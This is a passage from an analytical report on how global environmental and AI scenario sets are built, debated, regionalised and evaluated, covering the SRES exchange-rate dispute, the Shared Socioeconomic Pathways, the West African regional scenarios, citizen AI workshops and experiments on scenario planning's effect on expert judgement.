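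The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity makes a large difference to the figures. In 1990, average income in the OECD countries was 38.2 times that in developing Asia at market rates, but only 8.6 times at purchasing power parity. In the A1 storyline, Asian income per head grows 144-fold between 1990 and 2100 at market rates, or about 4.6% a year. At purchasing power parity it grows 38-fold, or about 3.3% a year. Both pairs of figures come from *IPCC SRES Revisited*, a reply by fifteen people associated with the scenarios, including Nakicenovic and Grübler. The paper argues that the lower growth rate is in line with historical experience.

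They also replied that SRES had published both measures, that nearly all the literature it had to review used market rates, and that countries trade oil and grain at market rates. These are fair points, but only one of the six models was calibrated to purchasing power, so that measure covered a small part of the work. The tone of the reply was poor. Nakicenovic and colleagues accused the critics of inventing a problem and wrote that the "IPCC is not a debating society". They conceded that purchasing power is the better measure for comparing welfare, and that the scenarios had overestimated how fast emissions grew in the 1990s. SRES had assumed growth of 15% from 1990 to 2000, whereas inventories available by 2003 gave between about 6% and 14%.

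Did the inflated incomes also inflate emissions? Holtsmark and Alfsen (2004), in *PPP-correction of the IPCC emission scenarios*, answered this with a few lines of algebra. The scenarios close two gaps between rich and poor regions, one in income and one in emissions per dollar of output. Suppose that in 2100 the poor region's output is a fraction γ of the rich region's output Y, and that its emissions per dollar are ε times those of the rich region, which emits E in total. Then:

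poor region's emissions = (γ × Y) × (ε × E/Y) = γ × ε × E

Market exchange rates exaggerate how much poor countries must grow, but they exaggerate by the same factor how much energy those countries use per unit of output at the start, and therefore how much they can improve. Energy use is output multiplied by energy per unit of output, so output cancels, and the exchange rate cancels with it.

Holtsmark and Alfsen checked this on a B1 scenario. At market exchange rates, countries outside the OECD produce $246 trillion in 2100 and emit 16.7 tonnes of carbon per million dollars, for a total of 4.1 billion tonnes. Applying the same catch-up ratios to purchasing power instead lowers output to $96 trillion and raises emissions to 42.5 tonnes per million dollars, which again totals 4.1 billion tonnes. Holtsmark and Alfsen thus found two mistakes that offset each other, although Nakicenovic and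 colleagues had denied any mistake.

The cancellation holds only if the modellers did set both gaps by assumption. Holtsmark and Alfsen inferred that they had done so for emissions per dollar, mainly from the numbers, because SRES was not very explicit about it. In the next assessment, the IPCC (2007) reported that the few studies using purchasing power found no appreciable effect on projected emissions, provided the measures were used consistently. Some modellers did find differences. A section titled *The use of MER in economic and emissions scenarios modelling* traces these largely to assumptions about convergence and to how the modellers approximated the conversion between the two measures.

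Castles and Henderson were therefore right about incomes and had not shown much about emissions. But emissions were not the only use of SRES. Other researchers took its incomes to estimate how badly climate change would hurt people, and a country that is too rich on paper will seem able to afford sea walls that it can't build. In the B1 example, if price differences stay as they were in 1990, people outside the OECD end the century with higher real incomes than people inside it. Nobody seems to have intended that. (Price gaps normally narrow as countries develop, so the example overstates the problem.)

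Castles and Henderson also suggested, probably most usefully, that economic ministries and statistical agencies have a larger part in the IPCC's work. The team of more than 50 and the 89 reviewers had plenty of expertise in energy and climate, but a few more national accountants might have raised the issue while the scenarios were still drafts.

### What the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment added

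The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a United Nations initiative involving more than 1,300 experts, covered a wider subject. It examined what people get from ecosystems, including food, timber, flood control, clean water, and places of cultural value. Its scenario team began by interviewing leaders in government, business and non-governmental organisations, and consulted intended users as it worked. Some outsiders could therefore influence which questions the scenarios would address, whereas outsiders were asked to comment on SRES once drafts existed. The experts still wrote the text.

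The team again used two axes. Societies could become more connected or more regional, and they could deal with environmental problems in advance or only after damage appeared. This gave four futures up to 2050:

- Global Orchestration: a connected world that pursues trade and poverty reduction and repairs ecosystems after they fail.
- Order from Strength: a divided world that puts security first and also reacts late.
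- Adapting Mosaic: regions that experiment with managing their own ecosystems and learn from the results.
- TechnoGarden: a connected world that relies on engineered ecosystems and green technology.

The assessment's 2005 synthesis sorted the benefits into three groups: products such as food, regulating functions such as flood control, and cultural benefits. In Order from Strength, all three are in worse condition in 2050 than at the start of the century. In each of the other three scenarios, at least one group improves. A single projection would have given one figure for decline, which a reader could easily have taken as inevitable. From the four scenarios, a minister could see that large policy changes would limit some of the damage, and that different changes would protect different benefits. For example, a world that grows rich and fixes ecosystems late can feed people well while its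 flood protection deteriorates.

### Five societies without a climate policy

In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios itself and asked researchers to do it, while it kept the role of "catalyst". According to the chapter on scenarios in De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022), modellers then founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium to coordinate the work. Integrated assessment models combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate in one set of calculations. Two of the consortium's three founders had helped write the IPCC's earlier Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES).

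The new arrangement separated climate pathways from descriptions of society, which SRES had combined, so the researchers working on each did not have to wait for the other group. Climate modellers got four pathways for radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap in the atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. Each pathway is named after its forcing level at the end of the century, from 2.6 to 8.5. Other researchers worked from 2010 to 2016 to describe how societies might develop.

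The societal descriptions are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). SRES and the Millennium Assessment had both started with two driving forces and explored where they led. The SSP designers worked backward. They wanted to learn how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with climate change (adaptation), so they made those two difficulties the axes of a chart and looked for societies that would end up in each part of it. One pathway sits in the middle and the others near the corners. The growth assumptions in this table follow the summary in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025).

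| Pathway | Mitigation | Adaptation | Economic growth | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 Sustainability | Easier | Easier | High in poorer countries, medium in rich ones | Relatively low |
| SSP2 Middle of the Road | Medium | Medium | Medium, uneven | Medium |
| SSP3 Regional Rivalry | Harder | Harder | Slow | High, but low in rich countries |
| SSP4 Inequality | Easier | Harder | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | Relatively high, but low in rich countries |
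| SSP5 Fossil-fuelled Development | Harder | Easier | High | Relatively low |

Reasoning backward guarantees that a set of scenarios covers the differences its users care about. Neither GO-Science set includes a future that is both open and safe. A team that had started with a chart of "open or controlled" against "safe or dangerous" would at least have noticed that this combination was missing.

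Each SSP consists of a narrative and figures for factors such as population, income, education and urbanisation. None includes new climate policy or damage from climate change. The designers knew this made the SSPs implausible as complete futures, but if the income figures already included losses from drought, a researcher who calculated drought losses and subtracted them would count the same harm twice.

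### How common inputs make studies comparable

In an invented example, one team estimates that 200 million people will be exposed to river floods in 2080, and another estimates 320 million. Most of the difference comes from their population assumptions. The first team assumed a world of 8 billion people and the second a world of 12 billion, so their estimates are 2.5% and 2.7% of humanity. If both had assumed 9 billion, they would have reported about 225 and 240 million.

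The climate framework is a grid with five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) along one side and seven levels of forcing along the other, although some of the 35 boxes have no scenario. Researchers can keep the society fixed and compare levels of warming to learn what the warming does, or keep the warming fixed and compare societies to learn what effect wealth, institutions and population have. Because the whole field shares the grid, researchers working separately can study different boxes and still use their results together.

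This works only if everyone uses each scenario as a whole. The IPCC had already warned users of SRES not to combine the population figures from one scenario with the economic figures from another, since each scenario's figures were meant to be internally consistent.

The framework has been used very widely. For its 2022 assessment, the IPCC reviewed thousands of scenarios built on it, as Fan and colleagues report. Other researchers have added projections of governance, extreme poverty, gender inequality and the risk of armed conflict without changing the five underlying stories, and many have written regional versions.

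### A small circle of authors

The IPCC handed the work to "the scientific community", which in practice included many of the people who had done it before. The IPCC's fifth assessment referred to about 30 integrated assessment models, most of them developed in Europe, the United States and Japan. During the busiest years, the models' developers met almost every other month. People who meet that often come to understand each other's models, which they need to do to build a common set of scenarios, but they also come to share assumptions.

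According to De Pryck and Hulme's book, the models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, tend to select the cheapest path, and barely cover economies that stop growing. As a result, many scenarios that kept warming to 2°C or less relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, with technologies that did not exist at the necessary scale. Because nearly every model produced this result, it looked unavoidable, and critics complained that it helped governments put off harder choices.

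The modellers have responded by publishing documentation, data and, increasingly, code, and they argue that not all of these limits are built into the models. This is a good answer to other scientists, but it does much less for a farmers' union or a ministry in a poor country, which can read the documentation but still has no way to propose a sixth pathway. More documentation won't solve this problem, which Cash and colleagues would call one of legitimacy rather than credibility.

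### Which scenario is business as usual?

The most persistent dispute is about RCP8.5, the pathway with the highest emissions. Many researchers have used it as "business as usual", meaning what happens if governments do nothing more about the climate. Hausfather and Peters (2020) and Pielke and Ritchie (2021) warned against this, arguing that the pathway's assumptions, especially about future coal use, were outdated and implausible. A study that compares climate action with an implausibly bad alternative will overstate what the action achieves.

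Scenario experts answer that many futures are possible without new climate policy, that any of them can serve as a baseline, and that none should count as more likely than another. They have resisted attaching probabilities because they don't want people to read scenarios as predictions. A high-emissions pathway is also useful because a strong change in the climate is easier to tell apart from natural variation, and because planners of dams and nuclear plants need to know about bad cases.

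But users supply the missing probabilities themselves. The same thing had happened with the 1992 scenarios. Researchers often took one high-emission case, IS92a, as their baseline, despite the recommendation to use the full range, and SRES itself recorded the habit. After two such cases, convenors should expect it to happen again. A reader with time for only one scenario will probably choose the one that other people chose, even if treating all scenarios as equally valid may be a sound principle for authors. A modest remedy would be to say which scenarios have become hard to reach, without ranking the rest.

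### The cost of updating

The IPCC raised the question of replacing SRES in 2003, work on a new framework began in 2005, and the SSPs were ready around 2016. The 2001 and 2007 assessments used SRES, whose models were mostly calibrated to the world of 1990. Part of the delay was bureaucratic, and part came from the scenarios being shared. Every revision makes new studies harder to compare with old ones, so their thousands of users have a strong reason to keep the scenarios unchanged.

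The revision under way in 2025 and 2026 is piecemeal. Demographers have updated the population projections. The modellers who design common climate runs have been preparing new emissions pathways for the IPCC's seventh assessment. Their highest pathway is lower than the old 8.5 one, so they have accepted much of the critics' case. The five societal narratives remain in use. IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, hosts the data online, including model results from 2018.

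### Artificial intelligence in the pathways

The narratives predate the present wave of AI and contain almost nothing about it. In the commentary *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argued that this had become a serious gap, because the SSPs run to 2100, AI could affect every one of their drivers, and its development could quickly make the scenarios obsolete. The gap itself is easy to confirm. Fan and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the commentary, found that the narratives do not explicitly mention any digital technology, apart from one remark in SSP5 about global institutions.

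Fan and colleagues tried to fill part of the gap by projecting digital transformation to 2050 under each SSP. They measured it with a United Nations index of online services, telecommunications and education, and based their projections on how the index related to income per head, research spending and population in 62 countries between 2003 and 2020. Digital transformation advances most in SSP5 and least in SSP3. About 5% of people in those countries still live with relatively low levels of it in SSP5, compared with 45% in SSP3.

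This is useful for questions about unequal access, but it can't capture what worried Carlsen and colleagues. In the statistical model, countries become more digital because they become richer. If AI transforms economies, much of the causation runs the other way, and income per head, which the SSPs fix in advance, is one of the numbers that would have to change. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that breaks with past trends need separate study. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (2026), a later paper by Fan, Wilson and colleagues, adds the electricity demand of data centres, including those for AI, but it too adds AI to societies that the SSPs describe without it.

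In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports that Carlsen sees three ways forward. Researchers might give up on long-range social scenarios because the uncertainty is too great. They might replace fixed scenarios with a database of factors that each user combines to suit the question. Or they might let AI help write the scenarios. The database would be much easier to update than five finished scenarios. It would also weaken the common set, because researchers who each assembled their own future would again disagree about whether the world has 8 billion people or 12 billion.

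### Why other people adopted these sets

Public data helped a lot in making the scenarios shared. SRES put its figures in an online database, and IIASA's database now does the same for the SSPs. The modellers created it partly because the IPCC process required it and partly because they needed it to work together. Anyone can download the income path for SSP3 without asking permission, and others would notice if they changed it.

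A convenor also has to outlast the report. The IPCC has returned to its scenarios in every round of assessment since 1990, and the modelling consortium and IIASA keep the work going between rounds. The Millennium Assessment consulted users more thoughtfully at the start than the other assessments did, but it ended in 2005 and left no permanent office to revise its scenarios. Biodiversity had no standing body comparable to the IPCC until 2012.

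The IPCC is an official user of the scenarios as well as a convenor. Its three working groups, which cover climate science, impacts and mitigation, needed a common language for reports that governments had requested. Researchers who wanted the next assessment to include their results had good reason to adopt the common inputs, whatever they thought of the storylines.

Climate modellers' need for shared inputs may have mattered even more. A full climate model takes months of computing time, so a modelling group can run only a handful of pathways, and its results are more useful if other groups ran the same ones. The scenarios therefore had users before anyone had to be persuaded that the stories were good. A climate modeller can't start a run without an emissions pathway, whereas a government department can write its strategy without using GO-Science's five AI scenarios.

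## How are global scenarios adapted to regions?

An official in Burkina Faso's agriculture ministry can download the figures for SSP3, one of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), but the accompanying story describes the whole world and leaves out most of what the official has to decide. Researchers try to address this by rewriting the global scenarios for one region, or by helping people there write their own scenarios and then linking them to the global ones.

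*Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 155 regional versions of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) published between 2014 and 2021. About 55% were quantitative studies, which mostly derived regional figures from the global ones. Only nine studies started from local conditions and views. Some studies covered Africa, but none had a first author at an African institution.

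### How tightly to link

*Linking scenarios across geographical scales in international environmental assessments* (Zurek and Henrichs, 2007) distinguishes five levels of linkage. The descriptions in this table draw partly on *Linking regional stakeholder scenarios and shared socioeconomic pathways* (Palazzo, Vervoort and colleagues, 2017), which used the scheme in West Africa. The examples are invented, and all start from a global future of closed borders and slow growth.

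| Level | What the regional scenario shares with the global one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Everything | The region grows at the rate the global model gives it |
| Consistent | The main assumptions, with some local changes | Growth is slow and borders close, but two neighbours keep a fishing treaty |
| Coherent | Basic assumptions that can be matched, though the plot differs | A state collapses, and growth and trade collapse with it |
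| Comparable | The same concerns, with different driving forces | A story about food that turns on who governs |
| Complementary | Little more than a theme | A story about why young people leave farming |

Zurek and Henrichs also say that teams can write the global and regional scenarios jointly, in parallel, in alternating rounds, one after the other, or independently. The right choice depends on the issue and on whether the exercise is for education, scientific exploration or decision support.

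Tighter links between global and regional scenarios make results from different regions easier to compare and combine. For example, if every region's scenario has it importing a fifth of its grain, no region is left to export that grain, and the mistake shows up only within a shared global frame. But tight links also bring the global scenario writers' idea of what matters into the regional scenarios. In *Linking futures across scales*, Biggs, Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues (2007) found that tightly linked scenarios take a lot of time and money and often lose credibility at one or more scales. They recommend loose links for exploratory discussion with stakeholders and tight links for studying how events at one scale affect another.

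Simple downscaling can also be inaccurate. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), researchers in Finland used the global emissions scenarios as a common framework, but figures scaled down from them missed regional connections, such as the one between air pressure and sea level. The researchers needed regional models to keep the Finnish scenarios consistent with each other.

Making scenarios locally relevant can also narrow the range of futures they cover. Pedde and colleagues report that stakeholders in the German city of Flensburg wanted "as little change as possible", so the scenarios left out a highly unequal future in favour of a more familiar one. People in the region know things that global modellers don't, but they may also prefer not to think about the futures they most need to prepare for.

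### Four stories about who governs West Africa

In the West African case, a group started with loosely linked scenarios and tightened the link later. CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, ran the exercise through CCAFS, its programme on climate change, agriculture and food security. CCAFS chose participants with a regional council for agricultural research and the agriculture office of ECOWAS, the West African economic community.

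The three workshops had 94 participants in total. They came from ministries, weather services, research bodies, civil society groups, international charities, universities and the media, with a focus on Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Ghana. The organisers chose people more for their expertise and their ability to influence planning in their own organisations than for a right to a say. Palazzo and colleagues do not list companies among the participants, although private firms help to run the region in two of the four scenarios.

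At the first workshop, participants identified what drives change in food, farming and climate adaptation. They chose two axes: whether state or non-state actors dominate development, and whether short-term or long-term priorities dominate policy. Both concern governance, which participants considered the region's most critical uncertainty. They considered population and economic growth important but less uncertain, so these vary between the scenarios without defining them. At the second workshop, participants wrote the narratives using flowcharts and conceptual maps. At the third, they worked with modelling teams on rough estimates.

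The SSPs, by contrast, start from the challenges of mitigating and adapting to climate change. The two sets therefore covered similar topics within different frames, which makes them "comparable" in Zurek and Henrichs's terms. The researchers then paired each regional story with the SSP it most resembled.

| Regional scenario | Who leads, and with what horizon | Closest SSP | Where the two differ |
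|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Determination | States, long-term | SSP1 Sustainability | Less outside money for investment, and more room for corruption |
| Cash, Control, Calories | States, short-term | SSP5 Fossil-fuelled Development | Growth starts and stalls, so adapting to climate change is harder |
| Civil Society to the Rescue? | Non-state actors, long-term | SSP2 Middle of the Road | Weak governments leave private and civic plans only partly achieved |
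| Save Yourself | Non-state actors, short-term | SSP3 Regional Rivalry | Also resembles SSP4, but with unstable institutions instead of entrenched elites |

### From plus signs to model inputs

Participants described trends with plus, equals and minus signs, and gave a reason for each. Small groups had filled in different indicators, so the researchers checked the signs against the narratives and corrected inconsistencies. They then picked the indicators that two global farming models could use: population, economic output, crop and livestock yields, and the cost of farm inputs. The models were IIASA's GLOBIOM and the International Food Policy Research Institute's IMPACT.

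The researchers turned the signs into numbers by starting from the regional figures in the matching SSP and adjusting them to fit the signs and the story. For example, the scenario Cash, Control, Calories started from the fast growth of SSP5. In the participants' story, governments chase quick results, so income per head at first rises faster than in the other three scenarios, then slows, and falls slightly after 2040. The researchers rated each SSP assumption as a good, neutral or bad match for the participants' version and changed the SSP figure where the match was bad.

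A sign gives a direction and at best a rough size, so the modellers still had to choose the figures. Starting from the SSPs probably also kept the results closer to the global set. Even so, by 2050, income per head in all four regional scenarios is below what the SSPs project for West Africa. This suggests that the SSPs are based on assumptions of better government than people who work in the region were willing to make, though it doesn't prove the SSPs wrong.

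Population grows from 300 million in 2010 to almost 600 million in the Self-Determination scenario and almost 800 million in Save Yourself, a large difference given that participants had considered population growth relatively certain. Cropland expands by 46% in Self-Determination and 59% in Save Yourself, compared with 55% in SSP2. Climate change raises crop prices in 2050 by an average of 4% in Self-Determination and 15% in Save Yourself.

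Linking the regional scenarios to global models made it possible to see their effects on land elsewhere. Within West Africa, farmland expands more in Self-Determination than in any other scenario, because higher productivity makes farming more profitable. But the region also grows more of its own food, so other regions clear less land. For each additional hectare converted in West Africa, about 3.6 hectares are spared elsewhere, half of them in other parts of Africa. An environment ministry that looked only at its own region would miss this and rank Self-Determination as the worst scenario for forests and grassland.

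### What the link left out

In all four scenarios, the rest of the world follows SSP2. Because nothing else varies, it is easy to see what West African choices change. But it also means that the region's counterpart to SSP3, a story of rivalry and weak institutions, unfolds while conditions elsewhere are moderately good. Planners therefore can't use these scenarios to explore what would happen to West African food imports if the whole world turned to rivalry at once.

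Participants supplied indicators for inequality and for access to health and other services, but neither model could represent them. The four regional stories were also paired with only four of the five SSPs, which left out SSP4, the pathway about inequality. Palazzo and colleagues acknowledge the models' limits and suggest adding other models. Until someone does, readers who look only at the numbers will miss inequality, even though participants raised it.

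The researchers also didn't revise the original narratives in light of the model results, except when they used the scenarios with policymakers in particular countries. Burkina Faso used the scenarios to review its national plan for the rural sector, and Ghana used them to review its livestock policy. In Alcamo's story-and-simulation method, the model results routinely go back to the narratives' writers for revision. Palazzo and colleagues concede that this step would have made the scenarios more coherent from the start.

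Linking regional scenarios to global ones can change how other researchers describe the regional scenarios' origins. Participants wrote the West African narratives around their own axes, and the stories were linked to the SSPs afterwards. Yet the review by Pedde and colleagues describes the narratives as based on global SSP assumptions.

### Shared plots or shared values

The Global Environment Outlook, a series of assessments by the United Nations Environment Programme, has tied regional scenarios more closely to global ones. Its fourth edition, in 2007, kept four global futures from the previous edition: Markets First, Policy First, Security First and Sustainability First. Regional teams worked out how each would unfold in their part of the world. Readers can compare Africa and West Asia under Security First because both teams worked from the same plot. But a team that thought its region's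 future depended on something else had to fit it into one of the four. Pereira, Asrar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Grounding global environmental assessments through bottom-up futures* for building global assessments from local practices and perspectives.

The Nature Futures Framework from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses research on biodiversity, uses a triangle instead of storylines. Its corners stand for three reasons to value nature: for its own sake, for what it provides to people, and as part of a culture and way of life. A group decides where in the triangle its preferred future lies, then writes its own account of how to get there. A fishing port might choose a point near the corner for what nature provides, while an Indigenous community upstream might choose one near the culture corner, even if both want more salmon in the same river.

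Researchers can then compare what people in different regions want without first telling them what will happen. They can't add the results together, because two groups at the same point in the triangle may have assumed different populations, prices and climates. The framework also starts from futures people want, so it is less useful for preparing a region for futures its people would hate.

### Citizens in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

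No set of AI scenarios yet has the standing of the SSPs, so regional work on AI has had little to adapt. The most careful cross-national exercise instead used a common procedure across countries. In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) ran workshops on generative AI with 76 members of the public in July and August 2024. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan.

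Participants first tried a chatbot and an image generator. Facilitators then gave each group cards summarising news about AI in education, public services and the arts, mostly from local media and including projects that had failed. Each group picked one topic and a question about it, such as what would happen if AI learning companions became standard in education. They mapped the consequences outward in rings, voted on which to discuss, and rated how likely and how serious they were. Finally, they described a future they wanted, identified who would help, obstruct or lose out, and worked backward to the measures needed.

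These people wrote their own futures, whereas the British public in GO-Science's workshops reacted to finished ones. The groups in the three countries had different priorities:

| | Nigeria | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (groups) | 30 (5) | 23 (4) | 23 (5) |
| Participants known to be under 35 | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Topics the groups chose | Education 5 | Education 3, public services 1 | Education 2, public services 2, arts 1 |
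| Groups that raised safety and robustness | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Groups that raised privacy | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Would trust an international AI safety institute to make AI safe | 55% | 70% | 74% |

In Nigeria, 72% of respondents would trust the companies that develop AI to make it safe, more than chose any other institution. 70% had very little trust in their government, and 23% had none. All five Nigerian groups, and no others, stressed encouraging people to use AI, for instance to make up for a lack of resources. Japanese and German groups hoped for teaching tailored to each learner. Groups in all three countries worried about access, but Nigerian groups were especially concerned about people who can't afford devices or mobile data.

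The differences are suggestive, but they don't show what Nigerians, Japanese and Germans think in general, and Hohendanner and colleagues don't claim that they do. The participants were volunteers, those in Nigeria were younger, and those in Japan had less time. The groups also discussed different topics, and people may worry more about privacy when they discuss public services than when they discuss school.

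Every group kept generative AI in its preferred future. Hohendanner and colleagues find this noteworthy because the workshop allowed groups to leave it out. But participants were asked in each question to suppose that AI was already established, and people who dislike the technology are less likely to spend a day discussing it. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, reports that the wider project involved 284 people in six countries, some of whom were asked about facial recognition and similar technologies instead of generative AI. Approval of these technologies was less uniform, with 75% to 100% of participants, depending on the country, thinking they could be part of a desirable future. Indians and Germans were more critical than Bolivians, Nigerians and Japanese.

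So the dialogues started from scratch in each country, using the same method and questions. In Zurek and Henrichs's terms, the results are at most comparable. Nobody specified how capable AI would be in the imagined future, so a group in Nigeria may have pictured a cheap chatbot while a group in Germany pictured a system that could run a town hall. Like the Nature Futures Framework, which has a similar design, this approach lets researchers compare the groups' wishes but not combine their futures.

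### A European outlook with one moving part

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, took almost the opposite approach. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out three paths for AI over the next 36 months, with a probability for each: a plateau (5%), continued pace (50%) and accelerated pace (45%). The paths differ only in how fast capabilities improve. The institute calls them projections, and its full report acknowledges that they are not full scenarios.

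The appliedAI Institute first sets out paths for AI progress and then applies them to Europe. For each path, it describes effects on ten areas, including jobs, public finances and schools. It then lists 33 measures. The institute considers twenty of them worth taking on any path, and scenario planners call such measures robust actions. Another eight are for continued or accelerated progress, and five are for acceleration only. A region whose government can't agree on how fast AI will advance could still start with the twenty robust actions.

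The outlook does not build on any global scenario set. Nevertheless, its three paths could serve as one, because nothing in their definition is European. An institute in Brazil could take the same three speeds and write its own effects and measures, and readers could then compare the two regions at the same level of AI capability, which the citizen workshops don't allow. The loss is on the other side. European law, adoption and public reaction all appear as consequences of speed, so the outlook contains no pair of futures in which AI advances equally fast but Europe handles it well in one and badly in the other. (It does describe a hopeful outcome for each area, but as an aspiration, separate from the three paths.)

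### What a region can decide about AI

West Africa's scenarios held global conditions fixed and varied regional ones, while the appliedAI outlook varies global conditions and works out what follows for the region. Combining the two approaches in a regional AI scenario requires knowing which variables are determined within the region and which are determined outside it.

*Large scale scenarios as boundary conditions* treats a global scenario as a state of the world that stays stable under small disturbances from local and regional activity. This gives a usable test of what a regional scenario can treat as fixed. If Ghana rewrites its school curriculum around AI tutors, the capability of the best models in 2030 will hardly change, so a Ghanaian scenario can take capability as given. The same is true of the world supply of advanced chips and how cautiously frontier developers test their systems.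 A few companies and states decide these things, and most regions can only prepare for the results.

Adoption varies far more from place to place. The appliedAI Institute puts it at about 13% of enterprises in the European Union but 41% of large firms, and notes that public bodies there often need 12 to 24 months to procure a major IT project. Two regions with access to the same models could therefore be years apart in using them. Effects on jobs depend on adoption, on which occupations a region has, and on how easily employers can dismiss people. A country with many call centres would have a different scenario from one with many farms, even if both adopted AI at the same speed.

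Laws also differ by region, but a jurisdiction with a large enough market can change what developers build for everyone. A European scenario with strict rules on models may therefore need to change the global background too, whereas the same rules in a small country might only mean that a product isn't sold there.

Access is the hardest to classify because it depends on both local and foreign decisions. A government can subsidise mobile data or build a data centre, though the appliedAI Institute estimates that a data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation. But a government can't make a foreign company offer its best model or stop another state from restricting exports. The institute treats Europe's reliance on foreign chips, cloud services and models as a baseline condition for the full 36 months. It is reasonable to assume that Europe won't replace them in that time, but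 a supplier can withdraw access much faster than Europe can build an alternative, so European scenarios should treat continued access as an uncertainty.

A regional group could take two or three global backgrounds that differ in AI capability and foreign access, and write contrasting local responses to each. Three backgrounds with three responses to each give nine combinations, few enough that people can discuss them one by one and drop those that make no sense. Groups in other regions could use the same backgrounds, which would make their results easier to compare, and still choose their own local stories.

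Treating the global scenario as a fixed background works for Ghana and mostly for Germany, but not for the United States or China, where frontier developers are based and a domestic decision on chips or model releases changes the background for everyone else. At its scenario workshop, the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, ran separate American and global tracks. If the American group assumes an export ban and the global group assumes open trade, at least one of them will have to revise its scenario.

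## Do participatory scenarios change minds or decisions?

A group can write good scenarios without changing anyone's decisions. Organisers hope for four effects. Participants may judge the future better, for instance by becoming less sure of a single outcome. They may learn how the system under discussion works. Opponents may come to understand or trust each other. Governments or companies may change their policies. Each effect needs its own evidence, because an exercise can produce one without the others. For example, a workshop could improve relations between opponents but worsen their judgement about the future.

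Much of the evidence is anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that managers at the delivery company UPS decided to invest in retail locations because of a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market. The story may well be true, but nobody knows what the managers would have decided without the scenario, and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that changed nothing.

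### Does judgement improve?

A few researchers have run experiments. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked a similar question and got the opposite result. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, looked at framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether someone describes the same facts as a gain or a loss. All three studies used students. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with professionals on real decisions.

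| Study | Sample | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Give ranges for figures such as profit margin or market share | Before and after, no control group | Wider ranges, so less confidence |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades | A group without scenarios | More confidence |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 graduate management students | Strategic decisions | Traditional planning tools | Less framing bias, better decisions |
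| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts at three workshops | Recommend or reject investments for the next 30 years | Before and after, no control group | No overall change in confidence, more flexible choices |

Schoemaker attributes the wider ranges to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts. "A recession follows a banking crisis" can't be more likely than "there is a recession", but it often feels more likely. Detailed scenarios therefore make neglected futures feel more likely, which offsets people's overconfidence in the future they expect. However, the two errors may not be the same size, and a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow.

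Meissner and Wulf reported better decisions in their experiment, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. People who have just spent hours on a careful procedure probably tend to think they decided well.

### Transport planners and their highways

The workshops by Phadnis and colleagues are the closest of these experiments to real planning. A state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States each wanted advice on investments such as highways and rail lines. They invited executives, planners, academics and community groups. Each expert answered a survey a few days before the workshop. At the department and the port, the experts were asked whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

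The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to a group working on one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. Each group discussed its scenario and rated the investments for it, and its members took the survey again. After lunch, the groups presented their ratings to each other and discussed which investments looked useful in most scenarios, and everyone took the survey a third time.

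By the end of the day, experts at the state department had changed the direction of, or their confidence in, 55% of their 343 recommendations, and those at the port had done so for 70% of 285. But the changes in confidence mostly cancelled out, so the scenarios did not, on the whole, make these experts more or less certain. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it.

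It is hard to know how much of this change came from the scenarios. Some people will answer differently anyway if asked the same question twice in one week, especially on a fine scale. The port used a seven-point scale and the state department a four-point scale, which may partly explain why more answers changed at the port. A control group that took the survey twice without a workshop would have shown how much answers normally drift, but the researchers couldn't have one because the agencies wanted every expert's advice.

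The direction of the changes is more informative. After working with a single scenario, experts at the port tended to change their judgements of investments to suit that scenario. When their group had found an investment useful, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. When their group had found it wasteful, 69% were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. This result is partly circular, because shortly before the survey the experts had helped to decide which investments counted as useful or wasteful. Comparing how the randomly assigned groups rated the same highway would have been a cleaner test.

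Even so, experts with years of experience seem to have shifted their views towards the one future they had spent a morning discussing, although nobody had claimed that it was likely. A convenor who shows officials only one AI scenario, such as the most alarming one, could easily change their opinions without improving their judgement.

Experts who were most confident at first changed their judgements least. At both workshops, about 36% of their judgements changed after they worked with one scenario. At the state department, roughly 70% of the less confident judgements changed. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that people may discount a scenario that contradicts what they firmly believe. Some scenarios may also have matched what these experts already expected, and people already at the top of the scale can't become any surer.

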